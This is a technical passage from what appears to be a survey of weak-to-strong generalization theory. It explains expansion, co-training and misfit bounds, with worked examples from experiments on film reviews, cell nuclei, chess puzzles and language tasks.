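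A fully robust student can't reproduce all the labels. If it gets every correctly labelled example right, it must also correct at least 80% of the wrong labels, so it disagrees with at least 16% of all labels. Getting any of those correctly labelled examples wrong would only increase the disagreement. In Lang and colleagues' summary of the theorem, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student can't easily fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors.

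Consistency alone does not make a student correct, because a student that gives the wrong answer throughout the class is also perfectly robust. The third condition excludes this student because it would disagree with the 80% of labels that are correct. The weak labels are needed to choose between consistent answers, much as they are needed to name the groups under the cluster assumption.

The theorem assumes that the student is robust, but does not show that training will produce a robust student. A large network might be able to memorise every label and give neighbouring examples inconsistent answers. Whether this happens depends on the pretrained representation and on how the student is trained.

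### Robustness on average

The definition of robustness so far is strict, because even one odd paraphrase that changes the student's answer makes an example count as not robust. Neural networks often have such *adversarial examples*, small changes to an input that flip the output. If nearly every input has one, $P(\text{student not robust})$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

Lang and colleagues therefore also prove the theorem for students that are robust on average, which allows every example to have adversarial neighbours as long as they are rare. They call a student $\eta$-robust at an example if it gives a random neighbour a different answer with probability at most $\eta$. If this probability averages $\gamma$ over the labelled examples in the class, then by Markov's inequality at most a share $\gamma/\eta$ of them are not $\eta$-robust. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $\eta=0.2$, that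 share is at most 5%.

If the student may label a few pairs of neighbours differently, the data must meet a stronger form of expansion. Those pairs might be exactly the ones that link rightly and wrongly labelled examples, and then no correction would pass between them. *Robust expansion* therefore requires the neighbourhood to remain large after removing any set of links that carries up to a fraction $\eta$ of the total weight. A link has more weight if the examples it joins are common.

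This can be demanding. In a class where every example neighbours every other, ordinary expansion is 1. Links to wrongly labelled examples carry only a fraction $e$ of the weight, so removing a fraction $\eta$ of the total cuts the expansion constant $c$ to $1-\eta/e$. For a teacher with 20% errors, keeping $c$ at 0.8 requires $\eta=0.04$. In the worked case above, the simple bound then stays below the teacher's error rate as long as fewer than 6% of examples are not robust. To ensure that through Markov's inequality, $\gamma$ must be below $0.06\times0.04=0.0024$, which means the student may answer an example and a random neighbour differently only about once in 400 cases. Real students may well satisfy the conclusion without meeting this requirement, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

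### Film reviews labelled by two words

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on IMDb film reviews, using their "incredible" or "horrible" rule as the teacher. If a review contains both words, the more frequent one determines its label, and a tie leaves it unlabelled. The rule labels only about 6% of the reviews.

The student was a linear classifier on frozen features from SentenceBERT, a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. The neighbours were paraphrases. In one example from the paper, a reviewer found a film "an incredible burden", and the rule labels the review positive. Changing the phrase to "a horrible burden" keeps the meaning but leads the rule to label the review correctly, so the mislabelled review has a correctly labelled neighbour. Lang and colleagues generated such paraphrases with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4, and estimated expansion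 from five training runs.

| Labelled reviews | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with weak labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The student corrected the teacher's labels on negative reviews, where the bound is well below the teacher's error. On positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, so the theorem predicted no correction, and the student made none. The teacher was also worse on positive reviews, so expansion was not the only difference between the two classes.

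The bounds in the table come from the tighter version of the theorem. For negative reviews, the simpler formula gives 0.09 instead of 0.05, which is still below the teacher's error of 0.11. Both figures leave out the robustness term, which Lang and colleagues did not measure. This omission probably doesn't change the conclusion for negative reviews, because with the tighter formula about a quarter of the examples could fail to be robust before the bound rose above the teacher's error.

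The result for positive reviews is less clear than it looks in the table, which shows the worst of the five runs. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of the labelled positive reviews and the rule on 67.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, so there may have been a small correction or none. The gain on negative reviews was much clearer, with an average of 95.5% for the student and 89.5% for the rule.

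The measurement of $c$ also used clean labels and the trained students. Roughly, it compares how often a student is right about rewrites of wrongly labelled reviews with how often it is right about correctly labelled ones. A student that has learned to ignore the two words will both score well on this measure and correct the labels. The experiment therefore shows that the parts of the theorem are consistent with each other on real text, but not that the theorem can predict the outcome before training.

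A more informative comparison is with a student that uses only words (a *bag-of-words* model). With clean labels, this student reached 84.9% test accuracy, not far below the SentenceBERT student's 89.4%. With the rule's labels, it reached 50.1%, while the SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%. On the labelled reviews, the bag-of-words student's accuracy was 89.5% for the negative class and 67.1% for the positive class, identical to the rule's. It classified every other review as negative.

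The paraphrases are the same for both students, so the teacher's mistakes have the same correctly labelled neighbours. But the bag-of-words student changes its answer when "incredible" becomes "horrible", so it isn't robust and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Its features are good enough for the task, as the clean-label result shows, but they also let it express the rule exactly. A student's accuracy with clean labels is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do with weak ones.

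### A later measurement on cell nuclei

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, measured all the terms of the bound, including robustness, on a very different task: outlining cell nuclei in images of rat brain tissue. The teacher was Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, with some bad outlines removed automatically. To apply a theorem about classification, they treated each nucleus as one example and used annotated images from the training set to decide which outlines were correct.

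The teacher's error rate was 19%, and the student disagreed with 17% of the teacher's labels. Expansion was 0.43, and the student was not robust on 15% of the examples. These values gave a bound of 32% on the student's error, and the actual error was 16%. Bai and colleagues consider the two figures reasonably close and conclude that the theory matches the results.

The bound holds, but it is a weak test because a student that copied the teacher exactly, with an error of 0.19, would also satisfy it. The tighter formula gives about 0.25 with the same numbers, still above the teacher's error, so the theorem did not predict the small correction that occurred.

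The correction may also have other causes. The student used eight image channels, while the teacher used two. Bai and colleagues pasted nuclei on top of each other to create training examples of overlap, and excluded outlines with suspicious shapes from part of the training. All of these could improve the student even if neighbouring examples had no effect.

### Training for consistency

If robustness lets a student correct its teacher, it makes sense to train for robustness. Lang and colleagues suggest choosing a neighbourhood and a type of student for which expansion holds, then fitting the weak labels while keeping the student as robust as possible. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that score individual steps of biological reasoning. It filters the weak labels, uses neighbourhoods in training, and proves that requiring consistent answers does not worsen a standard bound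 on performance on new examples. However, that bound concerns performance against the weak labels, so it doesn't by itself show that the student corrects them.

The OpenAI team that introduced weak-to-strong supervision had already tried a simple form of consistency training in 2023. They had the student model rephrase each input and added a training term that penalised different answers to the original and the rephrased version. This brought no improvement on the language datasets they selected for the trial. The method was one of many they tried in preliminary trials, and they did not tune each one carefully.

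The theorem is compatible with this result. A large pretrained model may already answer rephrased questions consistently, leaving little for the extra term to change. The gains from plain weak-to-strong training could then still depend on robustness that the student acquired in pretraining. Lang and colleagues also note that label correction is common without adversarial training, and that earlier work found such training to be of limited value.

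Rephrasing may instead fail to connect the teacher's mistakes to its correct answers. The rule for film reviews made mistakes because of single words, which a paraphrase can replace, but a small language model that doesn't know which gas plants absorb will probably be wrong however the question is phrased. All the rephrased versions then have wrong labels too, so expansion is close to 0, and a student can be perfectly consistent while repeating the mistake. A useful neighbourhood would then have to link the question to others that depend on the same fact but that the teacher finds easier.

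The null result counts against a more optimistic reading of the theory, in which consistency between paraphrases is a general remedy for weak labels on language tasks. It can't show which condition failed, because the team reported neither how consistent the students were before the extra training nor how the teacher labelled the rephrased inputs. If the students' answers were already consistent, the extra training could add little robustness. If the teacher's wrong answers mostly stayed wrong after rephrasing, the problem was using paraphrases as neighbours, since they supplied few correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

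## Co-training: independent errors and examples the teacher left unlabelled

Paraphrases help little if the teacher makes the same mistake on every wording of an example. Co-training avoids this problem by giving the teacher and student different information about each example. Two examples can then look the same to the student but different to the teacher, so the teacher may mislabel one and get the other right.

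### Two views of the same example

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) developed co-training for classifying university web pages. Each page has two *views*: the words in the links that point to it, $x_1$, and the words on the page itself, $x_2$. Blum and Mitchell assume that either view alone would be sufficient to classify the page, given enough clean labels. A link that reads "my advisor", for example, probably points to a faculty member's home page. One classifier can use such links to label pages. A second classifier, which uses only the page text, can learn from those labels that "research interests" is typical of faculty pages. It can then label pages that have no such link, and those labels train the first classifier.

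Their main theorem also needs the two views to be independent given the true class $y$:

$$P(x_1\mid x_2,y)=P(x_1\mid y).$$

Among faculty pages, in other words, the text of a page is no help in predicting the wording of the links to it.

Suppose the teacher sees only the links and mislabels a share $e$ of faculty pages. Its errors are not random, since it makes the same mistake every time it sees the same link. But because the views are independent, the links to faculty pages with any particular text are a fair sample of the links to all faculty pages, so the teacher mislabels the same share $e$ of those pages. Among faculty pages, the errors are therefore unrelated to the text, and for a student that sees only the text, they are equivalent to random label flips. As with textbook label noise, the student can then learn the right answers, provided that the teacher is right more often than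 wrong in each of the two classes.

Blum and Mitchell use this to show that co-training can turn a very poor initial classifier into an arbitrarily accurate one, using only unlabelled examples. The second classifier must be able to learn its task despite random label flips. The initial classifier only has to be slightly informative, just as the word "handouts" makes it somewhat more likely that a page belongs to a course.

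Blum and Mitchell point out why this result is suspiciously strong. If the views are independent, only four ways of labelling the data always give both views of an example the same label: the true labelling, its exact opposite, all positive and all negative. The unlabelled data are therefore almost enough to solve the task, much as in Castelli and Cover's case, where the learner only had to find out which class was which. Blum and Mitchell conclude that independence is less plausible for web pages than it first seemed.

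Unlabelled data can help even without independence. Two pages must belong to the same class if they have identical text or if their incoming links have identical wording. Chains of such matches join the examples into connected pieces, each with a single label. If the pieces have shares $P_1,P_2,\dots$ of the data, the chance that $m$ random labels leave the next example's label undetermined is $\sum_j P_j(1-P_j)^m$. With ten equal pieces and 20 labels, this is about 12%, however many distinct pages there are. These pieces resemble the groups of the cluster assumption, except that a chain of matches can connect two members that are very different in one view.

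### What disagreement says about the student's errors

Independence makes it possible to calculate the student's error from its disagreement with the weak labels. Take one true class in a two-class task. Let $e$ be the teacher's error rate, $s$ the student's, and $d$ the share of weak labels that the student does not reproduce. The student disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong. If their errors are independent, then

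$$d=s(1-e)+(1-s)e=e+s(1-2e),$$

and therefore

$$s=\frac{d-e}{1-2e}.$$

With more than two classes, teacher and student can both be wrong and still disagree, so the right-hand side becomes an upper limit on $s$. Lang and colleagues restate Blum and Mitchell's result in that form.

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and the student disagrees with 26% of the teacher's labels, the student's error is at most $0.06/0.6=0.10$, half the teacher's. If the disagreement rate still exceeded the teacher's error rate by 0.06, the bound would be 0.075 for a teacher that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.30 for one that is wrong 40% of the time.

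According to the formula, $d$ can never be smaller than $e$. A perfect student disagrees with the labels as often as they are wrong, and any mistakes the student makes add to the disagreement. Comparing $d$ with $e$ is therefore a simple check on the independence assumption, and ordinary weak-to-strong training often fails it. The students that Burns and colleagues trained on language tasks often agreed with their teachers on more test examples than the teachers got right, which means that $d$ was below $e$. It was also below $e$ for the student that learned from the two-word rule on positive film reviews (0.29 against 0.33) and the one that outlined cell nuclei (0.17 against 0.19). The errors of these students can't have been independent of their teachers' errors.

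Shared errors matter a great deal. If $w$ is the share of examples that both get wrong, then $d=(s-w)+(e-w)$, so

$$s=d-e+2w$$

for any two classifiers on a two-class task. In the worked case, the same disagreement of 0.26 is compatible with very different students:

| Share of examples that both get wrong | Student error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 (independent errors) | 0.10 |
| 0.07 | 0.20, same as the teacher |
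| 0.20 (all of the teacher's errors) | 0.46 |

In weak-to-strong supervision, the teacher and student should err for different reasons, which is hard to arrange when both read the same text. A large model can probably pick up most of what a small one does, so the teacher's view is usually part of the student's, and the student can learn the patterns behind the teacher's mistakes. The experiment on science questions in the first section is an extreme case, in which the student had all of the teacher's features and hardly improved on the teacher.

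### Expansion in place of independence

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. They consider only positive examples, such as faculty pages, and two classifiers that either recognise an example with confidence or have no opinion. The data *expand* by $\varepsilon$ if, for any two sets of examples on which the classifiers might be confident,

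$$P(\text{exactly one is confident})\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\min\{P(\text{both are}),\,P(\text{neither is})\}.$$

Each classifier learns from examples that only the other recognises, so co-training would stop if there were none. If both are confident on 20% of the positive examples and neither is on 65%, then $\varepsilon=0.5$ requires at least 10% on which exactly one is confident.

Under independence, one round of training is enough, because even a classifier that recognises very few links picks out pages whose text is typical of the whole class. Expansion allows the views to depend on each other much more strongly. In one example from Balcan and colleagues, the data form clusters in each view, and every cluster in the first view occurs with only three clusters in the second. One label then spreads to three clusters, from these to others, and so on through the class. This takes repeated rounds,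 and they prove that the number needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

The proof assumes that a classifier is never confident and wrong, which a weak teacher can be. Balcan and colleagues give only a rough analysis of what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose a small share of examples have one view that looks positive and one that looks negative. At first, the number of recognised positives grows exponentially, while the share of false positives among the recognised examples rises only linearly. Once most of the positives have been found, the confident set can grow only by taking in negatives and its accuracy falls quickly, so repeated co-training has to stop at the right time.

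Plain weak-to-strong training has a single round, so a guarantee that depends on many rounds doesn't apply to it. A guarantee for one round requires more of the unlabelled examples to be direct neighbours of labelled ones.

### Examples the teacher left unlabelled

The second theorem of Lang and colleagues bounds the student's error on the examples the teacher left unlabelled, after the student has trained on the labelled ones. As before, it treats each true class separately. Let $e$ be the teacher's error rate on the labelled part of the class, $d$ the student's disagreement with those labels, and $r$ the share of unlabelled examples at which the student is not robust, meaning that it gives some neighbour a different answer.

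The theorem needs expansion in two directions. Take a set that makes up a share $u$ of the unlabelled examples, where $u$ is above some minimum $q$ and the student is robust throughout the set. If the student is wrong on the whole set, its neighbours must make up more than $cu$ of the correctly labelled examples. If the student is right on the whole set, its neighbours must make up more than $cu$ of the wrongly labelled ones. Then, provided that $d+r<c(1-q-e)$,

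$$\text{error on unlabelled examples}\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{e}{1-2e}\Big)r+\max\Big\{q,\;\frac{d-ce}{c(1-2e)}\Big\}.$$

The proof again counts disagreements. Let the student be fully robust and wrong on a share $u$ of the unlabelled examples. It gives the same wrong answer to their neighbours, which include at least $cu$ of the correctly labelled examples, so it disagrees with all of those labels. It also gives the right answer to the neighbours of the remaining $1-u$, which include at least $c(1-u)$ of the wrongly labelled examples, and disagrees with those labels too. Hence

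$$d\;\ge\;(1-e)\,cu+e\,c(1-u),$$

and solving for $u$ gives the last term of the bound.

Having *wrongly* labelled neighbours improves the guarantee because some of the student's disagreement must then be corrections, which leaves less room for mistakes. With $e=0.2$, $d=0.26$ and $c=1$, the bound is 0.10. A simpler theorem in the same paper, which assumes only expansion to the correctly labelled examples, gives a bound of 0.325.

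Co-training is the special case in which two examples are neighbours if they have the same student view $x_2$. A student that sees only $x_2$ can't tell such neighbours apart, so it is robust everywhere and $r=0$. If the views are independent, Lang and colleagues show that $c=1$ and $q=0$, and the bound becomes $(d-e)/(1-2e)$, the formula derived above. This bound holds for both labelled and unlabelled examples, because the student can't distinguish them from $x_2$. The bound loosens quickly as expansion weakens. In the worked case, it rises from 0.10 at $c=1$ to about 0.15 at $c=0.9$ and 0.21 at $c=0.8$, which is above the teacher's error rate.

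Lang and colleagues measured these quantities for the film reviews that the two-word rule leaves unlabelled. Their bounds use a version of the theorem with a separate constant for each direction:

| Unlabelled reviews | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on student error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
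| Student error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are well below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing, and the student satisfies both. On positive reviews, the bound of 0.33 is close to the measured 0.29. The student did not clearly correct the rule's labels on positive reviews, but it still did well on those the rule had left unlabelled, so coverage expansion doesn't depend on label correction.

The result for negative reviews is weaker than it looks. The theorem applies only if $d+r$ is below $c(1-q-e)$, which is at most $0.16\times0.89=0.14$ here. Disagreement alone is 0.12, so the student must be non-robust on less than about 2% of the unlabelled reviews for the theorem to apply, and nobody measured that fraction. The condition leaves much more room for non-robustness on positive reviews.

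The self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues can't be applied to this case. We would have to count every unlabelled example as a teacher mistake, and the teacher would then need to label more than two thirds of the data, but the rule labels about 6%.

### Do different errors predict larger gains?

Goel and colleagues tested whether weak-to-strong training works better when teacher and student make different mistakes. They paired each of four teachers (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion), and tested the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the original OpenAI experiments. Before training each student, they measured how similar its answers were to the finetuned teacher's, using a version of their chance-corrected agreement that accounts for the models' probabilities. They then trained the student on the teacher's labels with the confidence loss, so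 the results don't cover training without it.

Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to the teacher, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Goel and colleagues measure gains from the student's own accuracy before training, rather than from the teacher's accuracy. Much of the correlation probably arises because a student that starts near chance on a task will differ from any competent teacher and also has the most to learn from its labels. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation fell to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but similarity then accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

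The averages over all 180 training runs were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on clean labels (the ceiling) | 86.3% |

These correspond to a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues also split the test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model had answered correctly. Where only the ceiling model was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it rejected most of the teacher's mistakes on questions that a model of its size could answer. Where only the teacher was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge that passed from teacher to student. Some of it must be luck, because two training runs of the same large model won't make exactly the same mistakes, and when a question has only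 two possible answers, changing a wrong answer makes it right. Still, the ceiling in the PGR formula is not a hard limit. A student that was right wherever either the teacher or the ceiling model was right would have an accuracy of 89.2%.

The study supports the co-training account only in part. It shows a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse to establish a cause. The study also measures similarity before training, which is not quite what the theory is about. A student may start with very different mistakes from the teacher's and still learn the teacher's mistakes from the labels, in which case its errors after training are not independent.

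Independent errors may also be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two benchmarks, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, beyond the overlap expected by chance at their accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This is a bad sign for strong models that teach one another, though it doesn't show how much human mistakes coincide with a model's.

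### Several teachers

Using several teachers is another way to get varied errors. If three teachers are each wrong on 20% of questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority vote is still wrong on 20%.

This independence is among the teachers, not between teacher and student. If a student's errors are independent of a single teacher's, that teacher's mistakes look random to the student, and with enough labels it doesn't need a second teacher. A second teacher is most useful when the student can imitate the first. Even then, the student may learn whatever mistakes remain in the combined labels.

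Research on combining simple labelling rules supports the view that the student matters more than how the rules are combined. Many methods estimate how reliable each rule is from how often it agrees with the others, usually by assuming that the rules err independently. Lang and colleagues report from that literature that most of these methods do not significantly outperform a simple majority vote once a final classifier is trained on the combined labels.

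Li and Cai give a theoretical reason. For students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, a teacher's value depends on the part of its errors that the student absorbs. Two teachers may therefore look redundant in a direct comparison of their errors yet complement each other for a particular student, or the reverse. According to Li and Cai, published weak-to-strong methods that combine several language models mostly set the weights by hand or by rule of thumb. Disagreement between the teachers isn't enough to determine the best weights, because they also depend on any error that all the teachers share, which disagreement can't reveal.

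### Keeping only the confident labels

A teacher that can judge its own reliability can leave the doubtful examples unlabelled. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) justifies this practice for co-training by proving an error bound for rules that label only some of the examples. Lang and colleagues say that careful selection can be critical when language models supply the labels. They cite the earlier *Co-training Improves Prompt-Based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang, Agrawal, Kim and Sontag, 2022) among the methods that keep only the examples labelled with confidence.

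Burns and colleagues tried a simple version, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. They saw this on both language tasks and chess puzzles, even though the teachers' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy.

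The voting argument from the cluster assumption suggests why. With $k$ independent votes and an error rate of $e$, the reliability of the majority depends on $k(\tfrac12-e)^2$. Keeping only a fifth of the labels divides $k$ by 5, so it pays only if $\tfrac12-e$ grows by a factor of more than $\sqrt5\approx2.24$:

| Accuracy of all weak labels | Accuracy that the top fifth must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
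| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | not possible |

This rough calculation puts the turning point about where Burns and colleagues found it, but it leaves out two things that make discarding uncertain labels less useful. Their weak labels were probabilities, so an uncertain label already had less influence on the student, and discarding it gained less. The examples a teacher is sure of are also unlikely to be typical. A student trained only on them has to rely on coverage expansion for the other examples, which may be too different for that to work.

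Selective labelling can work even though confidence filtering gave poor results. *Trust Functions* succeeded by selecting labels with the help of the teacher's internal states.

### From easy examples to hard ones

In the extreme case of selective labelling, the teacher labels only the easy examples and is always right on them. Then $e=0$, and the simpler theorem of Lang and colleagues limits the student's error on the hard examples to $r+\max\{q,\,d/c\}$. If $c=0.5$ and $q$ is small, a fully robust student that gets 5% of the easy examples wrong gets at most 10% of the hard ones wrong. If $c=0.05$, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on how many hard examples have easy neighbours.

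Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, where the student has to find the best move. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, which goes up when people fail to solve it. They finetuned models with clean labels on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. They then tested the models on all puzzles, and separately on hard ones rated above 2000. Most training sets contained 50,000 puzzles.

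The models did well on average across all test puzzles, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated below 800. They often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, they did about as well as the same models without finetuning, or slightly worse. Training had moved them towards what works on easy puzzles.

The theorem is about classes rather than chess moves, so it applies here only by analogy. Still, we would expect this pattern if a puzzle rated 1500 has many easy neighbours and one rated 2200 has few. Ratings measure this imperfectly because they reflect what people find difficult, which may differ from what a model finds difficult, and because they apply to the whole solution, while the models only had to find the first move.

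Co-training also suggests which examples could help a student progress from easy cases to hard ones. Suppose that some examples contain an easy pattern that the teacher recognises, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The two patterns act as the two views. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label the mixed examples correctly, and the student can learn from them what the hard pattern means. For example, suppose that 40% of examples have only the easy pattern, 20% have both and 40% have only the hard one. A teacher that is right on 90% of examples with the easy pattern and guesses between two labels on the rest has an accuracy of 74%. A student that learns the hard pattern from the mixed examples, and becomes equally reliable with it, reaches 90%. Without mixed examples, the student can't learn what the hard pattern means, however many easy examples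 it sees. On this account, a teacher should focus on labelling mixed examples, even if it is slightly less certain about them.

Language tasks don't come with difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues constructed two. The first was the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, answered the question correctly. They trained on clean labels and kept the number of examples constant so that only the difficulty changed. Including harder questions generally raised accuracy, which shows that training only on easy questions can lower accuracy even when every label is right. Large models nevertheless often did well after training on easy questions alone.

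For the second measure, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and say which was easier, and then trained students on the easiest 30% or 50%. The students generalised very well to harder questions. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model. If the ratings are noisy, the "easy" set contains some hard questions, and generalisation looks better than it is.

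## Misfit: errors the student cannot represent

The student doesn't copy some of its teacher's mistakes because it can't represent them. A student that can only fit straight lines, for example, can't copy the wiggles in its teacher's predictions. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem about numerical predictions. It proves that the student improves on its teacher by at least the *misfit*, which is how far the trained student's predictions remain from the weak labels. Unlike guarantees based on expansion, this one doesn't depend on neighbouring examples.

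### The theorem and its proof

Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for example $x$, $g(x)$ the teacher's prediction and $s(x)$ the trained student's prediction. Write $\|g-f\|^2$ for the average squared difference between $g$ and $f$ over all examples. Then $\|g-f\|^2$ is the teacher's error, $\|s-f\|^2$ is the student's error and $\|s-g\|^2$ is the misfit. The theorem states that

$$\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|g-f\|^2-\|s-g\|^2,$$

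under these conditions:

- The student gets as close as it can to the weak labels in average squared distance, over all examples rather than a finite sample.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
- The set contains the truth, $f$.

The set is convex if training changes only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network, because averaging two linear layers gives another linear layer. The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, so the teacher's errors can be completely systematic.

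The proof treats functions as points in space. Training finds the point in the student's set that is closest to $g$, which is the *projection* of $g$ onto the set. Since the set is convex, it contains the whole straight path from $s$ to $f$. Move a small fraction $t$ of the way along that path. The new point can't be closer to $g$ than $s$ is, so

$$\|s+t(f-s)-g\|^2\;\ge\;\|s-g\|^2.$$

Write $\langle a,b\rangle$ for the average of $a(x)b(x)$ over all examples. Expanding the left side and dividing by $t$ gives $2\langle f-s,\,s-g\rangle+t\|f-s\|^2\ge0$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, this becomes $\langle f-s,\,s-g\rangle\ge0$. The teacher's error is

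$$\|f-g\|^2=\|f-s\|^2+\|s-g\|^2+2\langle f-s,\,s-g\rangle,$$

and the last term is not negative, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. Geometrically, the three points form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at $s$, and the theorem is the Pythagorean inequality for such a triangle.

With an unrestricted linear layer, the student could also move from $s$ directly away from $f$ and stay inside its set. The same argument then applies in both directions, so the last term is exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit.

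In the misfit theorem, all of the student's distance from its teacher counts as improvement. This is a much stronger conclusion than the arithmetic of agreement allowed for classification, where some of the student's disagreements with its teacher are new mistakes.

### Two teachers with the same error

Suppose the student's set is linear and contains the truth. The teacher's error function, $g-f$, then splits into a part inside the set and a part orthogonal to it, and the squared sizes of the two parts add up to the teacher's error. The student reproduces all of the part inside the set and none of the orthogonal part.

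Two teachers can have the same error of 5 and produce very different students:

| | Error inside the student's set | Error outside it | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Teacher B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In a simple example, the truth is a straight line and the student can only fit straight lines. Teacher A's predictions mostly wiggle around the right line, while teacher B's follow a line with the wrong slope. The student smooths out teacher A's wiggles but learns teacher B's wrong slope. More labels from teacher B would only make the student fit that slope more closely.

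If the student can represent the teacher's whole error, it copies the teacher exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem correctly guarantees no improvement. This matches the result of the science-question experiment by Burns and colleagues.

### When the truth lies outside the student's set

Real students rarely represent the truth exactly. Li and Cai give an exact formula for this case when the student is a projection onto a linear set. Let $P$ keep the part of a function inside the set and $Q$ the part outside, and let $e=g-f$. With clean labels, the student would learn $Pf$ and have an error of $A=\|Qf\|^2$. With weak labels, it learns $Pg=Pf+Pe$. The difference from the truth is $Pe-Qf$, and these two pieces are at right angles, so

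$$\text{student error}=A+\|Pe\|^2,\qquad \text{gain}=\|Qe\|^2-A.$$

The student removes the filtered error, $\|Qe\|^2$, but adds its own clean-label error, $A$, so it improves on its teacher only if $\|Qe\|^2 > A$.

Li and Cai use the same 4-and-1 split with $A=2$. The student's error is 3 if the larger part lies outside its set and 6 if it lies inside. The first error is 2 lower than the teacher's and the second is 1 higher, although a student trained on clean labels would outperform the teacher in both cases. In squared error, the PGR is 2/3 in the first case and −1/3 in the second.

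Misfit and gain are now different quantities. The misfit is $\|Qg\|^2$, and Li and Cai's formulas imply that

$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}-2\langle Qf,\,Qg\rangle.$$

The last term can be as large as $2\sqrt{A\times\text{misfit}}$ in either direction. Even if $A$ is only 1% of the misfit, the gain can be anywhere from 80% to 120% of the misfit. Charikar and colleagues prove a similar result for convex sets, with an error term that grows with the square root of the student's clean-label error. Their version also allows for a finite number of weak labels, which adds error terms that shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

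A large misfit can also mean a large loss. If the teacher is perfect, the student can only move away from the truth, and the loss equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues produced this result in a simulation by swapping the roles, so that an eight-layer network taught a two-layer one. The plot of gain against misfit became a mirror image of the original. They then restored the roles but cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With less data, the eight-layer network learned the poorer representation, and misfit again corresponded to a loss. Misfit is therefore a sign of improvement only if the student's representation is good enough for the task.

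### Cross-entropy and non-convex students

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, where models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to *Bregman divergences*, a family of loss measures with a similar geometry. Each comes from a strictly convex function $\psi$:

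$$D_\psi(x,y)=\psi(x)-\psi(y)-\langle x-y,\nabla\psi(y)\rangle.$$

This is the gap at $x$ between $\psi$ and its tangent at $y$. Squared distance belongs to this family, as does the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions. Projection onto a convex set satisfies a Pythagorean inequality for every member. Cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the model, which gives

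$$\text{student's cross-entropy}\;\le\;\text{teacher's cross-entropy}-\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}).$$

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The theorem requires a student that minimises KL(student ‖ teacher), whereas ordinary training on weak labels minimises KL(teacher ‖ student). The guarantee therefore applies to a modified training method, not the one used in most published experiments.

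The convexity assumption also fails for ordinary logistic classifiers, which turn a linear score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Averaging two such curves with steps in different places gives a staircase, which is not a logistic curve, so the set of these classifiers is not convex. Without convexity, the student function closest to the teacher can be less accurate than the teacher. If the truth is 2, the teacher predicts 0 and the student can only predict 2 or −1.5, training picks −1.5 because it is closer to 0. The student's squared error is then 12.25, against 4 for the teacher.

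Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by training a weighted average of $k$ classifiers, which makes the set closer to convex. The inequality then holds up to an error proportional to $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of classes. With 100 classifiers, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is 0.14 for two classes but 3.2 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Charikar and colleagues had also simulated non-convex sets by adding one of three common nonlinear functions after the linear layer, and found that gain still followed misfit.

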